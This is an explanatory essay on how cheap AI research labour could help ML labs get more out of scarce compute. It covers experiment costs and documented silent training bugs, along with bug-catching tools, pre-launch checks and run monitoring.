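# How AI research labour could improve experimental design, bug removal and early stopping of machine-learning experiments

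## Why might abundant labour make scarce compute go further?

Theory can rarely predict which ways of building and training AI models will work best, so machine-learning researchers mostly find out by training one model with a change and another without it, then comparing the two. Each experiment takes research labour, which is the thinking, coding, checking and analysis done by people and increasingly by AI systems. It also takes compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. If AI systems learn to do skilled research, labour could become cheap and plentiful while chips stay scarce. How fast AI then improves depends partly on whether the extra labour can help researchers learn more from the same chips, for instance by removing bugs, stopping useless runs early or designing better experiments.

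### One experiment, from idea to decision

A typical experiment tests whether a new optimiser beats the old one. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) after each batch of training data. With a better rule, a model reaches the same quality after less training. Coming up with the idea, perhaps from a paper or a hunch about why the old rule is slow, takes only labour. Writing the new rule and fitting it into the lab's training software is also labour, apart from a few minutes of chip time to check that the program starts.

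Suppose that, for the small test, the researcher trains models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) each. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one training run needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. To estimate the cost, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiply by the rental price. With values within their ranges (a chip that reaches a quarter of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, at $2 an hour), the run takes about 80 minutes on one chip and costs under $3.

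A fair comparison needs more than one run per optimiser. The researcher has to tune the learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimiser takes, separately for each one. They also have to repeat runs to measure seed noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting values or data order. Testing two optimisers at five learning rates each, with three runs per setting, takes 30 runs and costs about $80.

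If the new rule looks good, the lab tests it in a larger run, because some improvements vanish as models grow. A model with 30 times the parameters, trained on 30 times the data, takes 900 times the compute. Each run costs about $2,400, and the comparison needs at least two. Before using the optimiser to train its flagship model, the lab may also want a near-frontier experiment, which would use a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the compute of its largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If a lab's largest run took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a 1% experiment would cost about $450,000 per run on the same assumptions.

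During these runs the chips do nearly all the work, and the researcher only monitors them. Analysing the results takes more labour. The researcher compares the learning curves (each model's loss, or error, as training proceeds) and checks whether the gap between them exceeds the seed noise and whether it shrinks with scale. Someone then decides whether to adopt the optimiser, drop it or test it again.

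Labour becomes much cheaper relative to compute as runs get larger. An hour of a well-paid researcher's time costs more than all 30 small runs together, so it makes sense to launch those runs first and think later. A researcher would think carefully before launching a $450,000 run.

### Where a lab's compute goes

Labs use chips to test ideas (experiment compute), to carry out the final training run that produces a model for release (training compute, as used here), and to run finished models for users (inference compute). Labs rarely publish the split, and the fullest outside estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu calculated that final training runs took only 9.6% of the R&D money. Roughly 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year therefore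 went to final training, 26% to inference and 67% to the rest of R&D.

Those 67 cents are an upper limit on experiment compute, since they also cover generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The underlying figures are also uncertain. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over. Still, the pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that reported the totals in stock-market filings.

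Newer figures separate R&D from inference but do not divide R&D any further. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported spending of $16.3 billion for that year, which would put R&D at about $8 billion. R&D's share fell from 2024, but the amount spent on it grew. At Anthropic, R&D still took most of an $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

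Anthropic spends enough on compute for small inefficiencies to matter. It spent almost $10 billion on chips and the infrastructure around them between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If more than half of that was for R&D, wasting a tenth of the R&D portion would cost over $500 million a quarter.

### The compute objection, and the reply

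Intuitively, extra labour would not help much, because machine learning is an empirical field and compute limits progress however many researchers there are. If the lab in the example had a hundred times as many researchers, they would think of many more optimisers, but these would all have to wait for the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as depending on each other, since researchers need compute to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and chips are of little use until someone has an idea to test on them. Economists call such inputs complements.

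Some evidence suggests that algorithmic research is coming to need more compute. Experiments take most of labs' compute spending, which Epoch AI attributes to the large amount of compute needed to test whether an algorithm still works at scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. These estimates exclude whatever compute labs spent on ideas that failed, because the catalogue contains only ideas that made it into those models.

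The question arose in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own algorithms, without additional hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two major obstacles to such an explosion: fixed compute limits experiments, and training each new generation of models can take months.

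One argument is that labs get little information from much of the compute they use, a point that also came up in the 2024 interviews with AI researchers behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). For example, a test comparing a new optimiser with an old one could go wrong in several ways. A silent bug in the new optimiser's code might let the run finish normally but with a worse result, so the researcher drops a good idea. The researcher might tune the new optimiser carefully but leave the old one on its default settings, so that the comparison mostly measures the tuning. Or the two learning curves might be far apart a third of the way through, but both runs continue to the end because nobody is awake to stop them.

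Labs have had to ration researchers' attention, so more labour might prevent mistakes that more chips would not. Denain and Wu note that R&D work tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. That suggests some compute could be saved, though they do not measure how much of the inefficiency comes from avoidable mistakes. Labs already have people working on the problem. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". A large part of that job is to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. Abundant labour would therefore add to an existing effort, and the easiest savings may already have been made.

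### Information yield

The argument is easier to check with a definition. Information yield is how much a research programme learns, for its decisions, per unit of experiment compute:

information yield = (share of runs that are valid × information per valid run) ÷ (compute actually spent per run)

The identity follows from counting runs. If a lab does N runs, a share v of them is valid, and each valid run adds information i, the lab learns N × v × i. If the average run uses compute c, the lab uses N × c in total. N cancels, so the lab learns v × i ÷ c per unit of compute. A run is valid if it carried out the experiment the researcher intended. The run with the buggy optimiser is therefore invalid, while the run against a badly tuned rival is valid but has a low i.

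Information theory gives one way to measure i. A researcher who gives the new optimiser a 50% chance of being better has one bit of uncertainty. If the experiment raises that chance to 90%, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. A researcher who was already 95% sure had less than 0.3 bits left to gain, however well the run went. Only bits that could change a decision count towards yield.

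Bug removal raises v. Better design mainly raises i, by aiming each run at an open question and making the comparison clean enough to answer it. It can also lower c when a smaller experiment would do. Ending runs before their planned finish also lowers c. This can be halting, which means ending or pausing a run because something in it is broken, or early stopping, which means ending a sound run because more compute would add little information.

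Early stopping here means ending an experiment once the comparison between two models is clear enough to act on, even if both are still improving. The aim is to get an answer with less compute, and the researcher will probably discard both models. In textbooks, the term usually refers to a way of getting a better model by limiting overfitting. A model that trains too long on limited data can begin to memorise it, and its error on fresh data then starts to rise. The researcher stops training around that point and keeps the version with the lowest error on fresh data.

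The table uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. It starts from a lab where 80% of runs are valid and every run uses its full planned compute.

| Change | Effect on the factors | Yield multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Bug removal makes 90% of runs valid | v rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.13 |
| Broken runs halt after a fifth of their planned compute | c falls from 1 to 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Sound runs stop at 60% of their planned compute, losing 5% of their information | c falls from 1 to 0.68; i falls by 5% | 1.40 |
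| Better design adds 30% to the information per valid run | i rises by 30% | 1.30 |
| All four together | v = 0.9, c = 0.56, i up by 23.5% | 2.48 |

No single change in the table yields more than a factor of 1.4, but together they are equivalent to having about two and a half times as many chips. The identity also limits the gain from removing bugs. Since v cannot exceed 1, a lab with 80% valid runs can gain at most a factor of 1.25 this way. A many-fold improvement is possible only if most runs today are invalid, or if experiments can become far smaller or far better chosen.

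The identity understates the value of catching silent bugs because it counts an invalid run as zero, and a wrong result is worse than no result if people believe it. Also, i has to mean what a run adds to existing knowledge. Otherwise, a lab could raise its apparent yield by repeating one easy experiment.

AI labour also uses compute, since an AI reviewer is a model running on chips. Suppose a review before launch raises the valid share from 80% to 90%. The review then raises yield only if it uses less than 12.5% as much compute as the run. For the $2,400 run in the optimiser example, that limit is $300, which would pay for a lot of checking. For the $3 run, it is less than 40 cents, so whether a review is worthwhile depends on how cheap AI labour has become.

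## How much compute do bugs and failures waste?

An experiment can waste compute in four ways: its code can crash, the hardware can break, a silent bug can let the run finish with a wrong result, or the experiment can run correctly but answer a misguided question. Cluster operators have good figures for crashes and hardware faults but know much less about silent bugs, which probably do more damage per fault.

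### Four kinds of fault

A crash usually wastes little compute. Suppose the new optimiser's code tries to add two tables of numbers that have different sizes. The program stops with an error message, often within minutes, and the researcher fixes the line and starts again.

Hardware faults matter most in large runs, where thousands of chips work together and one broken chip stops them all. Engineers replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The lab loses the training done since that checkpoint, plus the time the other chips sit idle. When the BigScience project trained its model BLOOM on 384 chips, each hardware failure erased an average of 1.5 hours of training and took another 5 to 10 hours to recover from, according to *L4* (2025).

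A silent bug produces no error message, and *TTrace* (2025) points out that the loss curve of an affected run can look much like that of a correct one. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no universal test for such bugs exists, because the right output depends on the function, the data and the context. A defective chip can also cause silent errors by sometimes returning a wrong number, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

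Some researchers would also count misguided questions as bugs. In Forethought's interviews, this wider definition included cases where a researcher runs an experiment and realises only on seeing the results that the question made no sense. One interviewee expected a significant gain if every experiment avoided such mistakes. These runs still count as valid but add almost no information, so avoiding them requires better experimental design.

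Silent bugs cost the most per fault because the lab pays for the whole run and then acts on the result. If the optimiser's code crashes, the lab loses a few minutes of chip time. But if a silent bug makes the optimiser look better than it is, the lab wastes $80 on small runs, then about $5,000 on two larger ones, and perhaps $450,000 or more on a near-frontier experiment. The follow-up runs may be wasted even if they have no bugs of their own.

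### Some documented silent bugs

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, found two silent problems while training a model with 32 billion parameters. One was in the shuffle, which should put the training data in random order so that each batch is a fair sample. Storing a random order for a huge dataset takes a lot of memory, so Marin's software calculated the order as it went along. Position x in the new order held item (a × x + b) mod N of the old one, where N is the number of items and a has no common factor with N except 1. This uses every item exactly once, but it isn't very random. With ten items, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. For some values of a, a batch can contain many related items.

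The other problem was that the training data included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Marin had already changed its software to remove them, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old data.

Both problems became apparent during the cooldown, the last stretch of training, when the learning rate falls and the share of high-quality data rises. Near step 190,000 of 192,000, the loss on training data shifted to a new level and stayed there. The loss on held-out data did not change, which suggested that the training data had changed and the model was fine. Seeing the GSM8K test questions during training should have raised the model's score, but it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. It had learned the questions in one format, and the standard test used another.

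Marin abandoned the cooldown and reran it with a better shuffle and different maths data. The abandoned attempt used 1.074 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the final model. By the six-operations rule, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations, or roughly $460,000 at the chip price in the optimiser example. The average score over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2, although some of the gain probably came from the new data. Marin kept the first 160,000 steps, which also used the old shuffle.

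A bug in a shared library can affect far more people. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, October 2024) reported an error in gradient accumulation, a common way to save memory. A researcher who wants to train on 32 sequences at a time, but has memory for only 8, can process four groups of 8, add up the corrections from each, and adjust the model once. The result should match training on all 32 together.

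It did not match, because the software averaged the loss within each group and then averaged those averages. That works only if every group contains the same number of tokens. Suppose one group has 10 tokens with a total loss of 30, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct average is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. Averaging the two group averages gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, because each token in the short group counts nine times as much as each token in the long one.

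Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), which appeared a day after the report, says the error made losses differ between runs with gradient accumulation on and off. muellerzr's *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) says most training frameworks had the problem. According to Plushcap's summary of the report, people first identified it in 2021, so it survived for about three years. Nobody knows how many runs it spoiled. Daniel and Michael wrote that it harmed everyone's training, including pretraining, but the arithmetic suggests a narrower effect, because the error disappears if a lab packs its text into sequences of equal length, as is common in pretraining.

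Some silent bugs take days to find even when experts know that something is wrong. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at ByteDance that used about a thousand chips to train a model on images and text. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert went off because the size of the model's corrections looked abnormal. Engineers spent five days repeating the run with different settings without finding the cause. It was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The bug corrupted a few numbers on one chip, and only when rare patterns of tokens came up. At first the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. The faulty code had been in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, for seven years.

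Zhou and colleagues give reliable diagnosis times for 11 such faults. Without their tool, engineers took between four hours and 14 days to find the cause, with a median of four days, and the fix was typically under ten lines of code. Other methods had failed to solve these cases, so ordinary bugs probably take less time to diagnose. For hard bugs, though, much of the labour and compute goes into finding the cause.

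OpenAI had a similar problem while training GPT-4.5. A bug in PyTorch's sum function caused silent errors that took extensive work to isolate, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The bug appeared rarely but kept recurring throughout the run, according to ZenML's summary of OpenAI's account. There is no public figure for how much compute it wasted.

A bug can also mislead researchers when the training is sound. Thomas (2026) compared several home-trained models with OpenAI's in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, then found an error in the evaluation code. After the fix, OpenAI's models still ranked highest, but the order of Thomas's own models changed. Anyone who had used the original results to choose which of those models to develop further could have picked the wrong one.

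### Measured failure rates

The best public figures are for interruptions to large runs. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automated recovery still kept more than 90% of that time productive, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

More recent runs have done better at similar or larger scales. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports up to 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 95–97% for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. At 100,000 chips, however, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure forces all the chips to spend 10 minutes restarting, only 8 of every 18 minutes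 are productive. Meta therefore developed a method that restarts only the group of chips containing the fault while the others keep training.

| Run | Chips | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, reported in 2025 | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, all chips restart together | About 100,000 | 44% |
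| Meta, only the affected group restarts | About 100,000 | 80% |

Hardware failures are a much smaller problem for ordinary experiments. Llama 3's training run had about half a failure per thousand chips per day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer chips, a similar rate of 0.6. At Llama 3's rate, an experiment on 64 chips would run for about a month between failures.

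Productive time also includes hours when a run continues but a silent bug is spoiling it. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to numerical errors or silent data corruption. These came from seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. The count includes only errors that someone noticed. At ByteDance, Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that silently corrupted data after passing the manufacturers' health checks.

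In logs from whole clusters, which cover small experiments as well as large runs, the share of chip time that went to failed jobs varies widely. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports a share of over a third on Microsoft's Philly cluster but 9.3% on SenseTime's Helios. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that about 40% of jobs failed on two clusters for developing language models, but they used only 10% of the resources. The lowest figure comes from *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), a study of a medical language-model project on 800 chips. There, 16.9% of jobs failed, but they took just 0.3% of chip time, which suggests that most of them failed early.

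Cancelled jobs are harder to interpret. They took 73.5% of chip time in the medical project and over 60% on the 2024 clusters. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous maximum length and stop a run once the model has converged or stopped making useful progress. Many cancelled runs therefore served their purpose. Others wasted compute, such as jobs on the 2024 clusters that stalled without an error message and occupied their chips until someone noticed.

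*torchtest2* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common silent bugs are relative to crashes. It examines 28 reported PyTorch problems with reproducible code, six of which turned out to be questions rather than bugs. Of the other 22, 13 stopped with an error message and nine were silent. In six of the silent cases, the mistake was outside the model. For example, one program shuffled the inputs and the correct answers separately, so they no longer matched. The sample is tiny and may undercount silent bugs, since people don't report bugs they haven't noticed.

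Bugs in the underlying software show a similar mix. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in three widely used packages for training and running models on many chips. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behaviour and failed installations. Almost half of the fixes took fewer than ten lines of code, but 6% of the bugs stayed open for more than a month and drew over ten comments. As in ByteDance's hard cases, finding the fault could take much more work than fixing it.

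The most important number here is b, the share of experiment compute that goes to invalid runs, but there is no public figure for it at any AI lab. Cluster logs are not enough to calculate b, because they record how a job ended, and a run with a silent bug ends normally. A lab where failed jobs use 1% of compute could have a b of 2% or 40%. Measuring b would require auditing a random sample of finished experiments, including those with unsurprising results.

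### Why small runs and reinforcement learning lose more

Coding bugs probably waste a smaller share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's interviewees said that large experiments do not lose much time to bugs because researchers usually run them at a smaller scale first. A small run may be the first time anyone has executed the code. By the time a lab commits $450,000 to a run, the code has usually worked several times and more people have had a reason to check it.

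A high bug rate in small jobs may not waste much compute overall. In the medical project, 77% of jobs ran on a single machine with eight chips, but they used only 1.8% of chip time. If half of those jobs, of typical size, had been invalid, they would have directly wasted about 0.9% of chip time. A lab that mainly runs small experiments would lose a larger share. Small jobs also left their chips underused for other reasons. Jobs on one or two machines spent about 70–75% of their time with the chips less than 20% busy, partly because tasks such as preparing data depend on other parts of the computer.

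Testing at small scale does not catch every failure. Wan and colleagues note that some errors in new code show up only under real production conditions. Small tests can also miss hardware faults. At ByteDance, a failure in a run on 1,024 machines did not recur when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the smaller group left out the faulty machine.

Reinforcement learning (RL) experiments typically have more bugs than other kinds, according to Forethought's interviewees. In RL, a language model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bugs can occur in any of these steps or in the handovers between them. The model's behaviour also determines its next batch of training data, so an early error can affect the rest of the run. And because scores fluctuate a lot even without bugs, researchers can easily blame a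 poor result on the idea they're testing when a bug caused it.

Yu and colleagues describe a silent bug that is particularly bad for RL. A data loader in the Colossal-AI package failed to move on to new prompts, so the program kept loading the same ones. Such a run could continue normally while the model practised on a fraction of the intended tasks. Individual examples do not show how much more compute RL loses, and there is no public estimate of b for RL either.

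### The most that bug removal could gain

Whatever the value of b, removing every bug raises the valid share from 1 − b to 1, which multiplies information yield by 1/(1 − b). If b were 30%, yield would rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A lab could increase its yield fivefold this way only if it were wasting 80% of its experiment compute on invalid runs.

The real gain could be smaller. The formula counts every invalid run as a total loss, but researchers still learn something from some of them. It also counts the extra valid runs as being as informative as the existing ones, although a lab presumably runs its most promising experiments first.

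False results can move a researcher away from the truth. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on whether the new optimiser is better, and a valid run would move the odds to 9 to 1 in favour. A silently wrong run of the same apparent strength moves them to 1 to 9 instead, and it then takes a valid run to get back to even. In the worst case, every invalid run cancels out a valid one that used the same compute. If a fraction b of the lab's compute goes to invalid runs, the lab then makes net progress on only (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b of its compute, and removing all bugs would multiply progress by 1/(1 − 2b).

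| Share of compute in invalid runs (b) | Gain if invalid runs teach nothing | Gain if every invalid run misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.50 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 5.00 |

The last column is too pessimistic for a real lab, because a bug that makes a bad optimiser look bad does not mislead anyone, and researchers tend to repeat surprising results. But the column leaves out the follow-up runs that a false success sets off. If 10% of compute goes to invalid runs, and each dollar of that leads the lab to waste another two dollars on follow-ups, the total waste is 30%. Removing the bugs would then increase useful compute by a factor of 1.43, compared with 1.11 under the simple formula.

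A false failure can be even more expensive, because nobody has a reason to look at the idea again. Suppose the new optimiser would have cut training compute by 10%, but a bug in the $80 test made it look useless. If the lab then spends $100 million training with the old optimiser, the bug has cost it $10 million.

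## How could AI labour catch faults before and during a run?

A colleague might have found the bug in that $80 test in twenty minutes. Researchers know many ways to catch such faults, but most take time that nobody can spare, so these checks are a natural first use for cheap AI labour. Checks before launch can keep a broken run from starting, and monitoring during the run limits how much compute a fault wastes before someone halts the run.

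### Checks before launch

Reading the code is the cheapest check. Suppose a researcher testing a new optimiser forgets the line that clears the last batch's corrections before the program calculates new ones. The corrections add up across batches, training becomes unstable, and the optimiser looks worse than it is. A reviewer who knows this mistake can spot it in seconds. But when a test costs only $80, researchers often run it without a review.

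Many faults are also in places a reviewer wouldn't look. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. Only 32% came from the user's own code and another 32% from the training framework. Most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware or the compiler, which translates a program into faster instructions. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) points out that most research on silent bugs has neglected compilers. An AI reviewer could read both the researcher's code and the framework's, which few people have time to do, though it couldn't find a defective chip that way.

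A unit test runs one piece of code on an input with a known answer. For example, if a parameter is 1.0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.5, plain gradient descent should move the parameter to 0.95. Unit tests catch mistakes like a wrong sign, but only in cases the tester thought of. A test of gradient accumulation that used groups with equal numbers of tokens would have passed despite the bug.

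Researchers rarely write unit tests for experiments because they expect to throw the code away within weeks. Ready-made tools make testing easier. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a library that checks a program before, during and after training, and *torchtest2* lets a researcher run a set of checks with a single call. AI models can also write tests for a specific experiment, including edge cases that a hurried person would leave out.

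To check that a model can learn at all, researchers can train it repeatedly on one small batch, such as eight short texts. A working model should memorise them and bring its loss close to zero. In one case that Jiang and colleagues examined, a user had set up the optimiser before the software made a new copy of the model's parameters. The optimiser was still attached to the old copy, so the model never learned. Training on a single batch would have exposed this within minutes. It wouldn't expose wrong answers in the data, since a model can memorise wrong answers as easily as right ones. The test uses very little compute, but the researcher has to change the settings and then restore them. It also usually passes, so people stop running it.

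A more demanding check is to write the same method twice, independently, and compare the results. The two versions won't match exactly even if both are correct, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. *TTrace*, which compares a program running on many chips with a trusted reference version, therefore calculates how large a difference rounding could cause and flags anything larger.

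*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks, before a run starts, that the plan for dividing a model among many chips is equivalent to the model's specification. This is meant to rule out a class of bugs that are hard to find by testing, but it would not catch an error in the specification itself.

Writing all the code twice doubles the programming work, so hardly anyone does it for a small experiment. AI labour could make it routine, but two copies of the same AI model may misread a paper in the same way. Suppose 10% of programs contain a fault, and an independent second version exposes 80% of faults. Then 2% of programs would contain an undetected fault. If half the faults came from misunderstandings that both versions share, the second version would miss those, and the figure would rise to 6%. The same problem affects AI code review when the reviewer and the author are the same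 model. A lab could make shared mistakes less likely by using models from different developers, or by letting the second model see only a written description of the method.

A rehearsal run takes a small model through the whole process: loading data, training for a few hundred steps, saving a checkpoint, restarting from it and evaluating the result. This exposes mistakes in the handovers between programs. If the loss jumps after the restart, for example, the checkpoint is probably incomplete. But a rehearsal won't reveal faults that appear only at full scale or late in training, like those that surfaced near the end of Marin's run. It also takes chip time and a place in the queue, so a team with a deadline may be tempted to skip it. AI labour can prepare the rehearsal and examine the output, but it doesn't make the chip time cheaper.

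### Rules learned from healthy runs

Software can also check rules that should hold throughout training. For instance, each call to the optimiser should change the model's parameters. Such rules are slow to write by hand and go out of date as the training software changes, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which learns rules from training programs that work.

TrainCheck records which functions a healthy program calls, in what order, and how the model and optimiser change. It then fills in templates to generate candidate rules, such as "these two sets of numbers are always equal" or "this function always calls that one". It tests each candidate against the recordings and looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

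The conditions were essential for catching a bug that affected BLOOM. The model was too big for one chip, so the software split most layers across several chips. Each chip also kept a full copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. But the code that limits unusually large corrections had a bug, and it applied the limit to these small layers on only the first chip, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the team took ten days to notice. The run used 384 chips, which came to about 92,000 chip-hours in those ten days. The team rescued the model by merging the copies, which took nine more days.

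In TrainCheck's recordings, the rule that parameters should match across chips failed 38 times for every time it held, because it is false for layers that the software has split. A method that kept only rules with a high success rate would have discarded it, but TrainCheck found that it always held for unsplit layers. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug on a small scale, the bug took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

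Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, 14 of which were not part of the study that guided its design. It caught 18, each within one training step. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and the size of the model's corrections caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. The comparison may be a little unfair to those alarms, because the researchers used the same settings for every error, but better settings would not help with a bug that leaves the loss unchanged. TrainCheck also helped the researchers find six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

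When TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, its false-positive rate on programs without known bugs was below 2%. The rate can be higher when the programs differ more. In the case of the optimiser attached to the wrong copy, TrainCheck had learned from a very different kind of model, and 52 of its 100 warnings were genuine. Many of the false warnings flagged that the program never called a function its model didn't need. Busy people tend to put off sorting through 100 warnings, but an AI model could do it in minutes.

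TrainCheck slowed most realistic training programs by less than 2%, so it saves compute overall if it prevents a lab from wasting more than about 2% of its compute. However, it doesn't work with PyTorch's compiler, which many researchers use to speed up training, and it can't monitor operations inside code written in languages other than Python. It also stores only a short fingerprint of each table of numbers, so it can detect that two tables differ but not that a learning rate is too high. One of the two errors it missed was a miscalculation that ended training too early but left every step that did run correct.

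### The cost of noticing late

Checks before launch can't stop a chip from failing in the third week of a run. A fault during a run wastes compute roughly equal to the number of chips multiplied by the time until someone halts the run. On 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3, a fault that goes unnoticed for 8 hours wastes about 131,000 chip-hours, while one caught in 10 minutes wastes about 2,700.

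An eight-hour delay in noticing a fault is realistic for a team that doesn't check its runs overnight. If a researcher looks at a run at 6 p.m. and again at 9 a.m., a fault that occurs at a random time in between goes unnoticed for 7.5 hours on average. The table gives the cost at $2 per chip-hour.

| Chips in the run | Noticed after 10 minutes | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
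| 8 | $3 | $16 | $128 |
| 16,384 | $5,500 | $33,000 | $262,000 |
| 100,000 | $33,000 | $200,000 | $1.6 million |

The right-hand column applies only to faults that leave the run going or make it hang. A crash ends the run, although the chips may sit idle until someone restarts it. A fault in a small experiment wastes little compute, but a lab may have hundreds of such experiments running overnight.

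Halting a healthy run on a false alarm also wastes compute. Wan and colleagues found that recovering a run on about 10,000 chips often takes more than ten minutes. On 16,384 chips, a ten-minute recovery wastes about 2,700 chip-hours. Catching a real fault after 10 minutes instead of 8 hours saves about 128,000 chip-hours, so halting on every alarm would save compute overall if there were fewer than 47 false alarms for each real one. If people would have noticed the fault after an hour anyway, the limit drops to five.

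That calculation leaves out people's attention. Engineers who get dozens of false alarms in a row will start to ignore them, or raise the threshold until the alarms stop. If an AI model can investigate each alarm before waking anyone, the lab can use more sensitive alarms.

### What to monitor

The most obvious warning sign is a sudden jump in the loss. ByteDance's monitoring software reacts when the loss or the gradient norm rises fivefold, or when a value becomes "not a number", the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the corrections calculated from a batch, and a sharp rise in it can show that training is becoming unstable before the loss gets much worse.

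A fivefold threshold catches explosions but misses slow damage. A lower threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. If the random variation in the loss followed a bell curve, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the expected value would go off about 135 times in 100,000 steps of a healthy run. A loss that stops falling is even easier to overlook. Jiang and colleagues report that during the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

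An alarm also doesn't reveal the cause. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it had no access to. Engineers traced 41 to the users' code and 21 to hardware or other infrastructure. A loss that turns into "not a number" can likewise come from bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. Finding the cause takes labour, and the chips may sit idle in the meantime.

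Slow hardware is easier to detect than to locate. The chips in a large run wait for each other at every step, so one chip that takes 20% longer can make every step 20% longer. All the machines then appear slow. To find the source, ByteDance's software checks which function each process is executing. Most healthy machines will be at the same point, so the software flags the group with the most outliers. It repeats this every ten seconds and, after five rounds, removes the group with the most flags.

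Chips that silently return wrong numbers are much harder to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of such chips in production training, found that some develop the defect as they age. The faulty chips often pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data, so the researchers built a tool that replays the exact work and data that triggered a failure. It dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues report that a standard diagnostic tool from Nvidia, which makes the chips, found only 70% of such faults there.

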